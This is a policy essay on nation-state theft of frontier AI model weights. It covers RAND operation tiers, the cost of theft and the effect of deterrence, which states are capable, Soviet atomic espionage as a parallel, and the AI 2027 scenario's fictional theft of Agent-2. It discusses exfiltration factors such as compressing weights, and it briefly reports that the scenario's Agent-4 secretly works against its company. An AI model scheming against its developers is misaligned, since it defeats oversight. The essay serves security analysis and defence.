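| Chance with an OC4 operation | Chance with an OC5 operation | Value above which OC5 pays better |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | $1.2 billion |
| 1% | 50% | $2.0 billion |
| 10% | 50% | $2.5 billion |
| 40% | 60% | $5.0 billion |
| 10% | 20% | $9.9 billion |

A top-priority operation makes most sense against a company that can stop ordinary state operations but not the very best ones, which is roughly what SL4 means. The state doesn't need its best people to get past weak defences, and even they add little against extremely strong ones. So a company that improves its security from SL3 to SL4 might stop most attempts to steal its models but still attract a much more serious one, if the models are valuable enough.

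A state could also spend an amount in between. For example, $100 million might buy a 30% chance of success. Spending that instead of $10 million would then be worthwhile once the model is worth $450 million, but going up to $1 billion would be worthwhile only if the model is worth more than $4.5 billion. If returns diminish like this, a rise in the value of models will usually lead to somewhat bigger operations, and only the most valuable models will justify spending the full $1 billion.

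Repeated ordinary operations may not be a substitute for a top-priority one, because the attempts wouldn't be independent. If they were, ten attempts with a 10% chance each would have a 65% chance of at least one success and cost $100 million in total, which is a better chance at a lower cost than the top-priority operation. But if the company has closed every route that an ordinary operation can use, all ten attempts will fail for the same reason. The company may also detect one of them and tighten its security. The case for OC5 depends on some targets being out of reach of any number of ordinary operations, and the experts disagreed about whether AI companies could become such targets.

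### How the penalty for getting caught changes the choice

In the last section's example, the risk of being caught added $500 million to the expected cost. Suppose it adds the same amount to both kinds of operation. An ordinary operation is then worthwhile only if the model is worth more than $5.1 billion, because the state runs a large risk for a small chance of success. A top-priority operation is worthwhile if the model is worth more than $3 billion. The ordinary operation is no longer the better choice at any value, so the state either mounts a top-priority operation or doesn't try.

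That example valued the catch-up gain at $2 billion and each extra month of research progress at $1 billion. A top-priority theft would break even at $3 billion. On these numbers, the state would leave alone a model with a research multiplier of 1.1, which was worth $2.2 billion to it. A model with a multiplier of 2 was worth $3.9 billion and would justify a top-priority operation. A close rival whose own AI was improving quickly gained only one month from a model with a multiplier of 5, so the theft would be worth $3 billion and would just break even.

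These figures are made up, and a more skilled team might well be caught less often than an ordinary one. But the example shows how automated research could move a state from making no attempt to making the largest kind, without a gradual build-up that the company might notice. It also shows that deterrence is limited, because threatening a bigger penalty will first put off half-hearted attempts, which the company had the best chance of stopping anyway.

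### What a billion dollars leaves out

A billion dollars isn't much money for a large state. RAND notes that the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, and another $2.6 billion to training. A top-priority theft costing $1 billion over four years would take up about 7% of an operations budget of that size each year. The United States could afford a dozen such operations at once, so something other than money must explain why RAND's experts described OC5 as only a handful of operations.

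Highly skilled people are the scarce resource. RAND's definition requires 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of anything publicly known, in fields that include hacking, physical break-ins and recruiting agents. One thousand is a tiny share of the more than 175,000 hackers that the head of the FBI implied China had in 2023, but a government can't hire people with these skills on the open market, and training them takes years. Most of those who exist already do work that somebody in the government considers vital.

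Unknown software flaws are also scarce. A service can repeatedly use a flaw that the software's maker hasn't discovered to break into thousands of organisations, but each use risks a victim noticing and telling the maker, who then fixes the flaw for everybody. A service that uses its best flaws against an AI company may therefore lose its access to a foreign army's computers. Placed agents are scarce too. An agent who has spent five years working up to a trusted job at a cloud company can probably steal only one big secret before having to flee.

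So the cost of a top-priority theft includes whatever the state gives up for it. If the displaced operation would have been worth $1 billion, the threshold in the first example doubles to about $5 billion. North Korea is a useful example because its hackers earn money. Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, told the US Senate in March that North Korea had probably stolen $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. Moving half of the people responsible to an AI theft for a year might therefore cost the regime $1 billion in lost income, in addition to what it spent on the theft.

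Past spending can make a theft cheaper. RAND's budgets are for the specific operation only and exclude the networks, tools and legal cover that the state has already paid for. An OC4 operation with 100 people for a year has $100,000 per person, which would pay for little more than their salaries. An intelligence service that broke into a cloud provider years ago for another reason might find that the provider now hosts an AI company. RAND therefore warns against judging a company's security by what an attack would cost to develop from scratch.

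Both effects matter for predicting what states will do. An intelligence service may try to steal a model that is worth fairly little if it can do so with what it already has. If it has to start from nothing, someone senior enough to take people off other work must believe that the model matters more than, for example, a rival's missile programme. Senior officials will be much easier to convince of this if awareness of automated research is wider.

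### Which states could do it

RAND didn't publish a list of states for each grade, so general rankings of cyber power are the next best evidence. A assessment by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, put the United States alone in the top tier and Australia, Britain, Canada, China, France, Israel and Russia in the second (Breaking Defense, 2021). A 2022 index from Harvard's Belfer Center put the United States, China and Russia in the top three places (S&P Global, 2022).

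These rankings measure much more than the ability to steal a closely guarded file. The London institute also credited the United States for its general strength in information technology. It called American offensive capability only "probably" the most developed in the world, because so much of it remains undemonstrated. The rankings are also four or five years old, and the best operations are secret. Still, it would be very surprising if the United States, China and Russia could not mount an OC5 operation. Gabbard named China and Russia as the most persistent and active cyber threats to the United States, which is consistent with this.

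Israel and Britain can probably reach OC5 too, at least with help from the United States. Journalists have widely attributed Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, jointly to Israel and the United States. The worm reached machines that weren't connected to the internet, the kind of barrier an AI company with very strong security would set up. France might also belong in this group, but there is less public evidence.

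Many more states can carry out OC4 operations. RAND includes "many foreign intelligence agencies" in this grade, so Australia and Canada almost certainly qualify. North Korea very likely does too, given how much it steals. It also has unusual experience in getting its people hired, having placed IT workers in foreign companies under false identities. RAND cites a 2015 allegation that North Korea's cyber operations cost $400 million to $800 million a year. An OC5 operation costing $1 billion over four years would take about a third to two thirds of that budget, so North Korea could perhaps afford one if it could find enough specialists. Iran is harder to place. Its hackers have done best against poorly defended targets, and the war that began in February 2026 has presumably given them more urgent work.

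Few of these states have a strong reason to steal an American research model. Most of the leading companies are in the United States, and its allies might get access by asking. Russia and North Korea have too few chips to speed up their research much. China has the ability, the chips and a stated aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, told AI Frontiers that a government-run "Manhattan Project for AI" would need SL5 only against a highly capable adversary with an AI project of its own, like China. Perhaps five or six states could mount a top-priority theft, but China may be the only one that would want to mount one against an American company to speed up its AI research.

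### How safe is "state-proof"?

RAND did not attach a probability or a time period to its security levels, so two people can agree that a company needs SL5 and mean different things. One participant in an online discussion of AI security proposed calling a company "state-proof" if there were an 80 to 90% chance that even a top-three-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal its weights over two years. The participant meant one of the three cyber operations that China ranked highest that year, which is about OC5.

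Another participant, who used to work in formal security, replied that nobody could protect a file in regular use that well for two years. This person thought that RAND's measures would not be enough, and that nobody would adopt them because the requirements for isolation and supplier control would each be unacceptable. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that the necessary measures might take around five years to develop and put in place.

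Dean used a different test, a 95% chance of stopping an attempt to steal the weights in under two months. Over a long period, this may be weaker than the forum proposal, though it sounds stricter. If the risk stayed the same every two months, a company that just passed Dean's test would have only a 54% chance of keeping its weights for two years. To meet the forum proposal, it would need a 98 to 99% chance of keeping them in each two-month period. In practice the risk would vary, since a patient operation may achieve nothing for a year and then succeed in a day. Two months is a sensible period if models improve so fast that an old one soon loses its value, but two years is a better fit for how an OC5 operation works.

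Even a company that met the forum's definition might not deter a determined state. A $1 billion operation with a 10 to 20% chance of success breaks even when the model is worth $5 billion to $10 billion, ignoring any penalty. The fivefold research model in the earlier example was worth $7.4 billion to a state with no research AI of its own. A government that believed numbers like these might reasonably attempt the theft, even knowing that it would probably fail.

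## Soviet atomic espionage: how effort grew with the value of the secret

A government can match its spending to the value of a secret only if it knows that value. In October 1941, a Soviet agent in London sent Moscow a British report concluding that an atomic bomb was feasible. Soviet leaders did almost nothing about it for a year. In August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, they made building a bomb the country's highest priority. Soviet atomic espionage is at least as well documented as any other theft of a strategic technology, so it is a good test of whether states try harder as they value a secret more.

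Both Soviet and American records document the theft. By 1992 the KGB had released about 300 pages of documents on it, including memoranda in which Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the Soviet project, assessed the stolen information. David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* is the standard history, described these documents for the Cold War International History Project (1994). In 1995 the NSA began publishing the Venona decrypts, Soviet intelligence cables from 1939 to 1945 that American codebreakers had partly deciphered.

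### The report that Moscow ignored

Six British physicists, known as the MAUD committee, calculated in a July 1941 report that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb and that the work might take two to three years. Churchill decided to go ahead. The British shared the report with American scientists, and in October Roosevelt told his advisers to explore the idea. That same month, Moscow received a copy from John Cairncross, one of the agents later known as the Cambridge Five.

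The Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) gives two reasons for Moscow's inaction. German armies were approaching the city, and a weapon that might exist in three years could not stop them. Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the secret police and intelligence, also suspected the Cambridge agents because their material seemed too good. The report they supplied was therefore worth less to him than to the Americans, who had received it from an ally whose scientists could answer questions about it.

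Historians disagree about Beria's role. The book review *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb* cites Soviet archives as evidence that Beria directed atomic espionage from the start of the war and alerted Stalin to the British and American plans in early 1942. This account and the one in which Beria doubted his sources may both be partly right, since a spy chief can doubt a source and still want more from it.

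Soviet officials had assumed that nobody could build an atomic bomb in the foreseeable future, but the secret reports gradually changed their minds, according to *Bomb Geographies* (Högselius and Klüppelberg). Stalin acted in September 1942, after information about German research had arrived by another route, but he committed very little. His decree, *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942, Wilson Center Digital Archive), ordered the Academy of Sciences to set up a special laboratory and report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible. The battle of Stalingrad was under way, and the laboratory struggled to recruit anyone. Spying also carried little risk for the Soviet Union at this stage beyond the loss of a few agents in Britain, because the British government needed the Soviets to keep fighting Germany.

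### Excellent information, small project

Kurchatov first saw the stolen papers in late 1942 and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. In a March 1943 letter quoted by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he told Mikhail Pervukhin, a senior official, that espionage had let his scientists "bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". He could judge the material because Soviet physicists had been working on the same questions. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium, close to the British figure, but the German invasion interrupted their work before they could publish.

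The best sources worked inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist and physicist who had fled to Britain, volunteered to spy while there and reached Los Alamos, the project's bomb laboratory, in 1944. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, also volunteered, approaching a Soviet representative in New York that year. David Greenglass, an army machinist at the laboratory, spied at the request of his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, and supplied part of a bomb's triggering mechanism. Historians identified a fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, only decades later, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

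Soviet intelligence was looking for such people. It codenamed the American project "Enormous", and Moscow told its New York station to make the uranium bomb a leading priority, as the historian John Earl Haynes explains in the Nuclear Museum's *John Earl Haynes’s Interview* (2017). But most of the spies acted out of communist conviction, so no amount of money would have reliably recruited someone like Fuchs.

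Fuchs told the Soviets that plutonium from a reactor releases stray neutrons, which would start the chain reaction too early in a gun-type bomb, the simple design that fires one piece of fuel into another. This was completely new to the Soviets, who could not yet make plutonium. Fuchs also described the American solution, implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. In Venona cables from spring 1945, Soviet officers discuss further material from Fuchs and Hall on separating the kind of uranium a bomb needs.

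Despite all this, the Soviet project stayed small. In September 1944, Kurchatov complained to Beria that the project was "completely unsatisfactory" compared with the colossal effort abroad (*Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, 1944). In May 1945, the two of them asked for another 400 people, including support staff. Holloway estimates that the whole project then had about 1,000 people or fewer. The Manhattan Project had employed more than 100,000 at its peak.

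Soviet leaders knew a great deal about the bomb but not how powerful it would be. Agents reported that the Americans would test a plutonium device on 10 July, with an expected yield equivalent to 5,000 tons of TNT. The test took place on 16 July and yielded about four times as much. The destruction of Hiroshima three weeks later seems to have shocked Stalin, though he had known about the American project for years.

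By spying on the Manhattan Project, Stalin risked his relations with an ally that supplied him with trucks, aircraft and food. It isn't clear how he weighed this risk. Getting caught could have had serious consequences, but the chance of it was fairly low. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the project, worried more about German spies, leaks and inquiries from Congress than about Soviet agents. The FBI and army intelligence shared the job of catching spies but did not get along.

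### After Hiroshima

On 20 August 1945 Stalin created a Special Committee of nine people, chaired by Beria, to supervise all work on the bomb (*Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op*, 1945, Wilson Center Digital Archive). The committee had its own staff and state bank account, and no outside organisation could ask about its work without special permission. Kramer's *Documenting the Early Soviet Nuclear Weapons Program* dates the all-out Soviet effort from the committee's creation.

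In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and promised him the utmost help, as Kurchatov recorded in *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (1946). Another translation of these notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive adds that Kurchatov should not look for cheap ways and should work quickly, even if crudely. By 1951, according to official figures, more than 600,000 people worked on the project. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, and more than 100,000 looked for it or mined it in the Soviet Union. The government found these workers even though the war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens.

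Stalin also wanted more spying. Point 13 of the August decree put Beria in charge of organising foreign intelligence on uranium and atomic bombs, and gave him control over every agency involved. But it is much less clear that the spying grew, and stealing the secret became harder just as it became most valuable to Stalin. The most valuable material, on the design of the plutonium bomb, came from Fuchs in June and September 1945. That September, Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with evidence of atomic espionage. Elizabeth Bentley, an American courier for Soviet intelligence, went to the FBI that autumn. Moscow told its officers in the United States to break off contact with many of their agents.

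In November 1945 Soviet intelligence also sent a physicist with a list of questions to Niels Bohr, the Danish Nobel laureate who had advised Los Alamos. Bohr appears to have revealed little that the Americans had not already published. But Kurchatov (1945) thought one of Bohr's remarks important enough to assign three leading theorists to analyse it.

The rise in perceived value therefore most clearly affected the resources the Soviet Union put into using the secret. The workforce grew several hundredfold, but the most important spying had happened earlier and at modest cost. Similarly, an intelligence service could steal an AI research model because an opportunity comes up, long before its government believes that automated research matters. Whether the government then gives the model a few servers or most of the country's chips may depend on how important it thinks automated research is.

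The Soviet hydrogen bomb followed a similar course. In 1948 Fuchs passed on American ideas for a weapon far more powerful than the first atomic bombs, and Soviet leaders set up two groups to study it. The physicists recommended going ahead in the summer of 1949, but Beria was preoccupied with the coming atomic test and did nothing. At the end of January 1950 President Truman announced that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb, and within about four weeks Beria had the necessary decrees drafted and Stalin had signed them. Truman's public announcement did more to change Soviet priorities than the stolen papers had.

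### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. Khariton, who led the design work, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had copied the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to work quickly. The Soviet government had formally given them that task in a June 1946 resolution, titled *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946) in the Wilson Center Digital Archive.

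In *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway estimated that spies saved the Soviet Union two or three years, and that it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), the historian Michael Gordin considered it an open question whether the spies saved any time at all, because Soviet scientists had to check and adapt everything they received. He accepted that the spies greatly reduced uncertainty, since Kurchatov's team could work on a design they knew had worked.

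The disagreement is partly about how much of the work a stolen design replaces. Kurchatov could not tell most of his scientists where his information came from, so they repeated much of the research believing it was their own. Fuchs and Hall described the bomb independently, which made a deception less likely, but Soviet scientists still needed to check the descriptions. In August 1945 the American government also published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had made the bomb, which gave Soviet engineers a useful guide to what worked. Historians can't easily separate the report's contribution from that of the spies.

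Kramer describes a fierce debate among Russians in the early 1990s over how much credit espionage and Soviet science each deserved for the country's nuclear weapons. Intelligence veterans and physicists both had reputations at stake. By the mid-1990s, most observers in Russia and the West agreed that spies had greatly sped up the first Soviet atomic bomb but had helped much less with the hydrogen bomb.

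Soviet uranium enrichment gives a rough check on Holloway's estimate. Soviet plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. With that fuel, Kurchatov could have used the gun-type design, which is much simpler than implosion. Even if his team had failed to work out implosion without spies, they could probably have tested a bomb in 1951 or 1952. That agrees with Holloway's date, although stolen material on enrichment may have sped up this route too. Espionage would have saved no time only if the Soviets could have had a working implosion design of their own by August 1949. That is possible, but a saving of about two years seems more likely.

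### Uranium then, chips now

In August 1945 the Soviet leaders did not know where they would get enough uranium. According to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Groves had secured 97% of the world's known supply, mostly from the Belgian Congo. Gordin argues that the shortage of uranium, the poor state of heavy industry and the needs of the civilian economy slowed the Soviet project most. Kurchatov estimated that finding 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Large deposits turned up in eastern Germany in 1946. Kurchatov had promised bombs for 1947, but problems with producing plutonium helped push the date back to 1949.

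A stolen design may have saved little time if the supply of fuel limited how fast the Soviet Union could build a bomb. Suppose that producing the plutonium took four years whatever the scientists knew, and that they could design the bomb in the meantime. The theft would have saved no time if they needed three years to design it themselves, and two years if they needed six. Stealing an AI model may likewise save little time for a thief who lacks chips for experiments.

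But the stolen design also let the Soviets do more with the uranium they had. Their low-grade ore was adequate for making plutonium in reactors, while separating enough uranium-235 for a gun-type bomb would have been slower and more expensive. A plutonium bomb works only with implosion, so the implosion design that Fuchs and Hall passed on partly offset Groves's control of uranium supplies. Stolen algorithmic insights could similarly help a state make up for a shortage of chips.

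American forecasters overestimated how long the obstacles would delay a Soviet bomb. Groves told the Senate in November 1945 that a secret Soviet project would probably take 15 to 20 years. In September 1948 the CIA thought the most likely date for a first test was mid-1953. Gordin thinks Groves was right about the obstacles but didn't account for Stalin's ability to direct much of the economy towards the bomb while his people stayed poor. Groves also seems to have ignored the spies, though he knew more about them than most forecasters did.

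An American official who expects a shortage of chips to hold China back could make the same mistakes. Chips are probably a firmer barrier than uranium was, because uranium turned out to be fairly common once governments looked for it, while making advanced chips takes factories and machines that the leading companies spent decades developing. But a thief with a tenth of the chips it wants can still get some use from a stolen model, while a country with too little plutonium can't build a bomb at all.

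### Where the comparison fails

The stolen bomb design helped the Soviet Union catch up a great deal, but it could not improve itself, so Soviet physicists had to do the next stage of research. As far as Holloway can tell, they invented the two-stage hydrogen bomb they tested in 1955 on their own. A stolen research model could do part of the equivalent work for its thief, though its direct usefulness would fade much faster than a bomb design's. Russia's atomic ministry still considered the 1945 bomb design dangerous in 1992, when it stopped a history journal from publishing the KGB documents, partly because one of them described the bomb in too much detail.

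Weights are also a complete product, whereas Soviet industry took four years to turn about 10,000 pages of technical material from its spies into a weapon. A state with enough chips and good engineers could use a stolen model far sooner. It could also test the model directly, so it would have less reason for the distrust that made Beria ignore the MAUD report. But Fuchs could keep much of what he knew in his head, and nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights, so the atomic spies are a closer parallel for the theft of algorithmic insights. Dean cites the proportion of spies among the project's 1,000 most important employees to support his assumption that 0.5% of staff with access to an AI company's secrets are compromised.

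The spies of the 1940s had the unusual advantage of working for an ally. Many American and British scientists sympathised with the Soviet Union, which was doing most of the fighting against Germany, and passing it secrets could seem almost like helping the war effort. Hall told the Soviets that theirs was the only country that could be trusted with such a weapon. China has no comparable following among American AI researchers. It would have to rely more on money, national loyalty, pressure on relatives or hacking, which could make an equally good source harder to obtain. AI companies also know that China is a rival, although most of their employees have not had government-style security checks.

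Most of the punishment came after the Soviet Union had its bomb, and it fell on the agents. American codebreakers identified Fuchs from Venona cables in 1949, and he confessed in January 1950. Julius Rosenberg and his wife, Ethel, were executed in 1953. Hall never faced trial, because prosecutors could not use the decoded cables without revealing that the United States could read them. A state that steals an AI model might be caught sooner. If the developer discovered the theft within weeks, the state would still be setting up its servers, and the American government would have more time to respond before the model made much difference.

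A foreign government in 2026 can learn without spies that models able to automate AI research may be valuable. OpenAI publishes estimates of how much work its agents do, and other companies describe similar gains. These reports fall well short of the proof that Stalin got from Hiroshima, and sceptical officials could dismiss them as marketing. But the government's own laboratories can check the claims using whatever models they already have, whereas nobody in 1941 could test an atomic bomb.

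## The theft of "Agent-2" in the AI 2027 scenario

No state is known to have decided to steal a model that can do AI research, so the most detailed account of such a decision is fictional. It appears in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story of AI overtaking humans that draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, China steals an American model in February 2027, a date still two months away as of December 2026.

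The authors didn't expect events to follow the story closely. In the AXRP podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that they chose what they thought most likely on the main points, such as government involvement, and then added details that were individually unlikely. The theft is still useful as a worked model of a state's choice, because the authors had to estimate numerically what the stolen model could do, how many chips China had and how fast American defences would improve. Readers who disagree with an estimate can change it and see whether China should still steal the model.

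### Steal now or wait

AI 2027 calls the leading American AI company OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real one. OpenBrain's main Chinese rival is DeepCent. In early 2026, OpenBrain's model Agent-1 helps it make algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI. AI 2027 calls this figure the progress multiplier. It accounts for the time researchers spend waiting for experiments, so it corresponds to the pace in the earlier worked example, not to the research multiplier. Overall AI progress speeds up by less, because better algorithms account for about half of it in the scenario and extra computing power accounts for the rest.

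OpenBrain's executives realise that China could speed up its own research by nearly 50% if it stole Agent-1. A year earlier, the worst they had to fear was a leak of algorithmic secrets. About 5% of the staff work on security, but the company mostly won't let them introduce rules that would slow research. Its defences stop only low-priority attacks (SL2 on RAND's scale).

By mid-2026 OpenBrain has reached SL3. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its best models are six months behind OpenBrain's. Its government starts merging the country's AI research into one project and sends most new chips to one enormous site. Its intelligence agencies think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. The leaders must choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model, which OpenBrain might by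 then protect too well.

AI 2027 doesn't show how the leaders weigh this, but we can make a rough calculation using figures from the scenario and from Dean, who wrote its security forecast. In mid-2026 China's own AI speeds up its research by a factor of about 1.3, compared with 1.5 for Agent-1. Six months with Agent-1 would therefore add 6 × (1.5 − 1.3) = 1.2 months of progress at the pace of researchers without AI. By early 2027 China's own factor is about 1.5, compared with 3 for the next American model, Agent-2, so six months with Agent-2 would add 6 × (3 − 1.5) = 9 months.

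If China can make only one theft attempt, Agent-2 is therefore worth more than seven times as much to it as Agent-1. If a theft in mid-2026 had a 60% chance of success, waiting would be better as long as the chance in early 2027 stayed above 8%. This estimate ignores China's chip shortage and assumes its leaders have more foresight than they really would, but waiting would still be better even after large corrections. A government that expects research models to improve quickly might leave a company alone for a long time, and the company shouldn't mistake that for a lack of interest.

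In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has Agent-2 by January 2027 and keeps it for its own research. Only about 200 employees and 50 officials know what the model can do, and several of them are Chinese spies. China's leaders wait until February to order the theft. Lifland told AXRP that they do so because OpenBrain's models are close to automating coding completely. American officials have also just seen Agent-2, but its hacking skills interest them most. They move AI from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities and add some security requirements to a defence contract, but these measures come too late to make a difference.

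Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 and fails, because it started too late and hadn't placed spies where it needed them. Its spies regularly steal algorithmic secrets from American companies, but Russia can do little with these because it has no serious AI project of its own. AI 2027 doesn't explain what Russia would have done with the weights. It could presumably have used them for hacking or sold them.

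### What China gains with half the chips

DeepCent first has to get Agent-2 running well on a mixture of chips, many of them older or made in China. AI 2027 estimates that this would take about a month, with Agent-2 doing much of the work. That may be optimistic, since in late 2026 OpenAI's agents did worst at writing the code that runs and serves models.

DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's computing power, which is the main reason it is still progressing at only half of OpenBrain's pace in August 2027. The power rule from the earlier example gives almost the same result. Under that rule, tripling the pace takes about 16 times the research labour. With half as many copies of Agent-2 per researcher, DeepCent would have about 8 times the labour. It would also have half the chips for experiments, and together these differences would bring its pace down to about 51% of OpenBrain's.

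The theft shortens China's lag from six months to two. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes this as China maintaining "near-parity". But two months is a long time at the scenario's pace of research. In late 2026, OpenBrain's algorithms improve up to twice as fast as researchers could improve them without AI, so a six-month lag is at most a year of progress without AI. Between June and August 2027, the pace rises from 10 to 25 times that of researchers without AI, so a two-month lag is about two to four years of such progress. China then has more to discover to catch up than it did before the theft, though it would have even more without Agent-2.

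The theft also makes it harder for the United States to slow down. In autumn 2027 OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that a later model, Agent-4, is working against the company. In the main version of the story, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it, partly because DeepCent is only two months behind.

### The American response

OpenBrain discovers the theft almost immediately, when an AI system monitoring its network detects an unusual transfer. The theft bears unmistakable signs of a state operation. The President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation. The attacks do no serious damage, because China has already gathered 40% of its AI computing power at a heavily protected site with no outside connections. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

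The White House also adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team. By May the government requires security clearances for everyone working on the company's models, and some foreigners and people who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs or their access. By August it is wiretapping employees. It has also tightened chip export restrictions and asked the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres, though by then officials are responding more to the speed of AI progress than to the theft.

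China expected OpenBrain to notice the theft, so it protected its own data centres beforehand, and the sabotage that followed did little damage. In the earlier rule for when an attempt is worthwhile, the penalty for getting caught was fixed, but a state that plans ahead can reduce it. If American intelligence saw China suddenly isolating its main AI site from the internet, that could be a warning of a planned theft, though China would also have reason to do this if it only feared American attacks.

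### Separate forecasts for weights and secrets

Dean's forecast splits each of RAND's five security levels into one for weights and one for algorithmic secrets. For weights, a company has to pass the two-month test from the discussion of RAND's scale. For secrets, the test covers the most useful 10 kilobytes of information from the past month, roughly 1,700 words of plain text. The company passes if it has a 95% chance of losing no more than one kilobyte of that, about one long paragraph.

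Dean estimates that stealing useful secrets requires getting out about a million times less data than stealing weights, though the forecast's own figures, one kilobyte and two terabytes a month, differ by a factor of two billion. By either figure, slowing a data centre's connections can delay a theft of weights by months but does nothing to protect secrets that fit in a paragraph.

| Dean's forecast | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
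|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's level for weights | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenBrain's level for secrets | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Size of its best model (terabytes) | 4 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| OpenBrain staff with access to key secrets | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Number of those passing secrets to China | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenBrain's progress multiplier | 1.3 | 2 | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |
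| DeepCent's progress multiplier | 1.15 | 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 200 |

The share of these employees who are spies or under coercion starts at the 0.5% that Dean took from the Manhattan Project and rises to 1% in 2026 as China takes more interest. The number of these employees falls in 2027, mainly because AI does more of the research, so OpenBrain can cut most people off from its secrets. But if each person has a 1% chance of being compromised, a group of 200 still has an 87% chance of including at least one compromised person. At 0.5%, the chance is 63%.

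Dean checked several of these guesses against anonymous polls of security professionals at two workshops, one in November 2024 with 27 answers and one in January 2025 with about 10. In the first, 78% agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030. Only 22% thought the government could bring a whole frontier project up to SL5 in less than six months, even if this were its top defence priority and it had more than $100 billion to spend. In the second, participants estimated a 51% chance of at least one spy or coerced person among 200 top researchers in an American government project, even if the government selected them to avoid this. This is equivalent to about 0.4% per person, somewhat below Dean's rate. Their estimate for a Chinese project was 32%.

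Poll participants gave a 47% chance that the American government would discover a theft of weights within a month, and a 42% chance that a very large computing cluster would meet SL5 before 2028. Dean raised both figures for the forecast, reasoning that AI progresses faster in the scenario and the government is more involved, and both events happen in the story. This is a reasonable way to write one coherent story. But if the two events were independent, the participants' estimates would imply only about a 20% chance of both, so the experts did not predict the quick discovery and the strong defences that follow. The samples were also very small, and people who attend workshops on AI security may worry about theft more than most of their profession.

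### One theft or several

China never steals Agent-3 or Agent-4. One author later wrote in an online discussion that this had been a toss-up, and recalled two main reasons for stopping at one theft. OpenBrain and the government could quickly and cheaply make another theft much harder and slower. China was also only two or three months behind by then, so it had less to gain.

The main defence in the scenario relies on the size of Agent-3's file, which is about 10 terabytes. OpenBrain closes many of the fast connections out of its data centres, so that copying the model the way Agent-2 was stolen would take more than three months. This wouldn't necessarily stop a top-priority operation (OC5), but American intelligence agencies are confident that they would detect one in advance.

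The two reasons depend on each other. A thief benefits from a stolen model between the day it has the whole file and the day its own models are just as good. If it starts copying when the model is new, that gives

useful time = lag − copying time.

The lag for Agent-2 was six months and copying it took negligible time, so China could expect about six useful months. Agent-3 would be out of date before China could run it, because copying it took more than three months and the lag was two or three.

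On AI 2027's numbers, a second theft would be worth more than the first if China could do it quickly, so the smaller lag would not by itself be a good enough reason against one. In August 2027, OpenBrain's AI speeds up its research by a factor of 25 and China's by a factor of 10. Two months with the better model would add 2 × (25 − 10) = 30 months of ordinary progress, again ignoring the shortage of chips. The same method gives nine months for the theft of Agent-2.

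Some Chinese leaders in *AI 2027* seem to agree. In August the doves suggest trying harder to steal the weights again, while the hawks want action against Taiwan, which makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. A government considering a war over chips would hardly refuse to spend $1 billion on a top-priority theft. It may have too little time, since such operations usually take years and OpenBrain's models go out of date within months. But China has already spent years placing spies in the company, so some of the work would already be done.

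A commenter who read a draft of the scenario before its release expected China to steal again, though they thought a single theft was plausible. They argued that developers were moving towards smaller models with more training after the initial stage, and that thieves could probably compress the files further than AI 2027 assumed. China might also use distillation to copy much of what the later training adds without taking the whole file. Dean's forecast also has OpenBrain's best model shrinking from 10 terabytes in April 2027 to five in December, as better algorithms make large models unnecessary.

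Later evidence favours the commenter. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that a model's file size is a much weaker barrier to theft than people had assumed. If copying Agent-3 took two weeks instead of three months, a thief with a lag of two or three months would get 1.5 to 2.5 useful months. On the figures above, that would be well worth another attempt.

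Limiting China to one theft also requires somebody to notice it. The workshop participants thought it slightly more likely than not that the American government would fail to find out within a month. If the company failed to notice too, it would have no particular reason to tighten its security, and China could come back for each new model. OpenBrain produces only three main models before its defences become very good at the end of 2027, so the disagreement is about whether China gets one of them or two.

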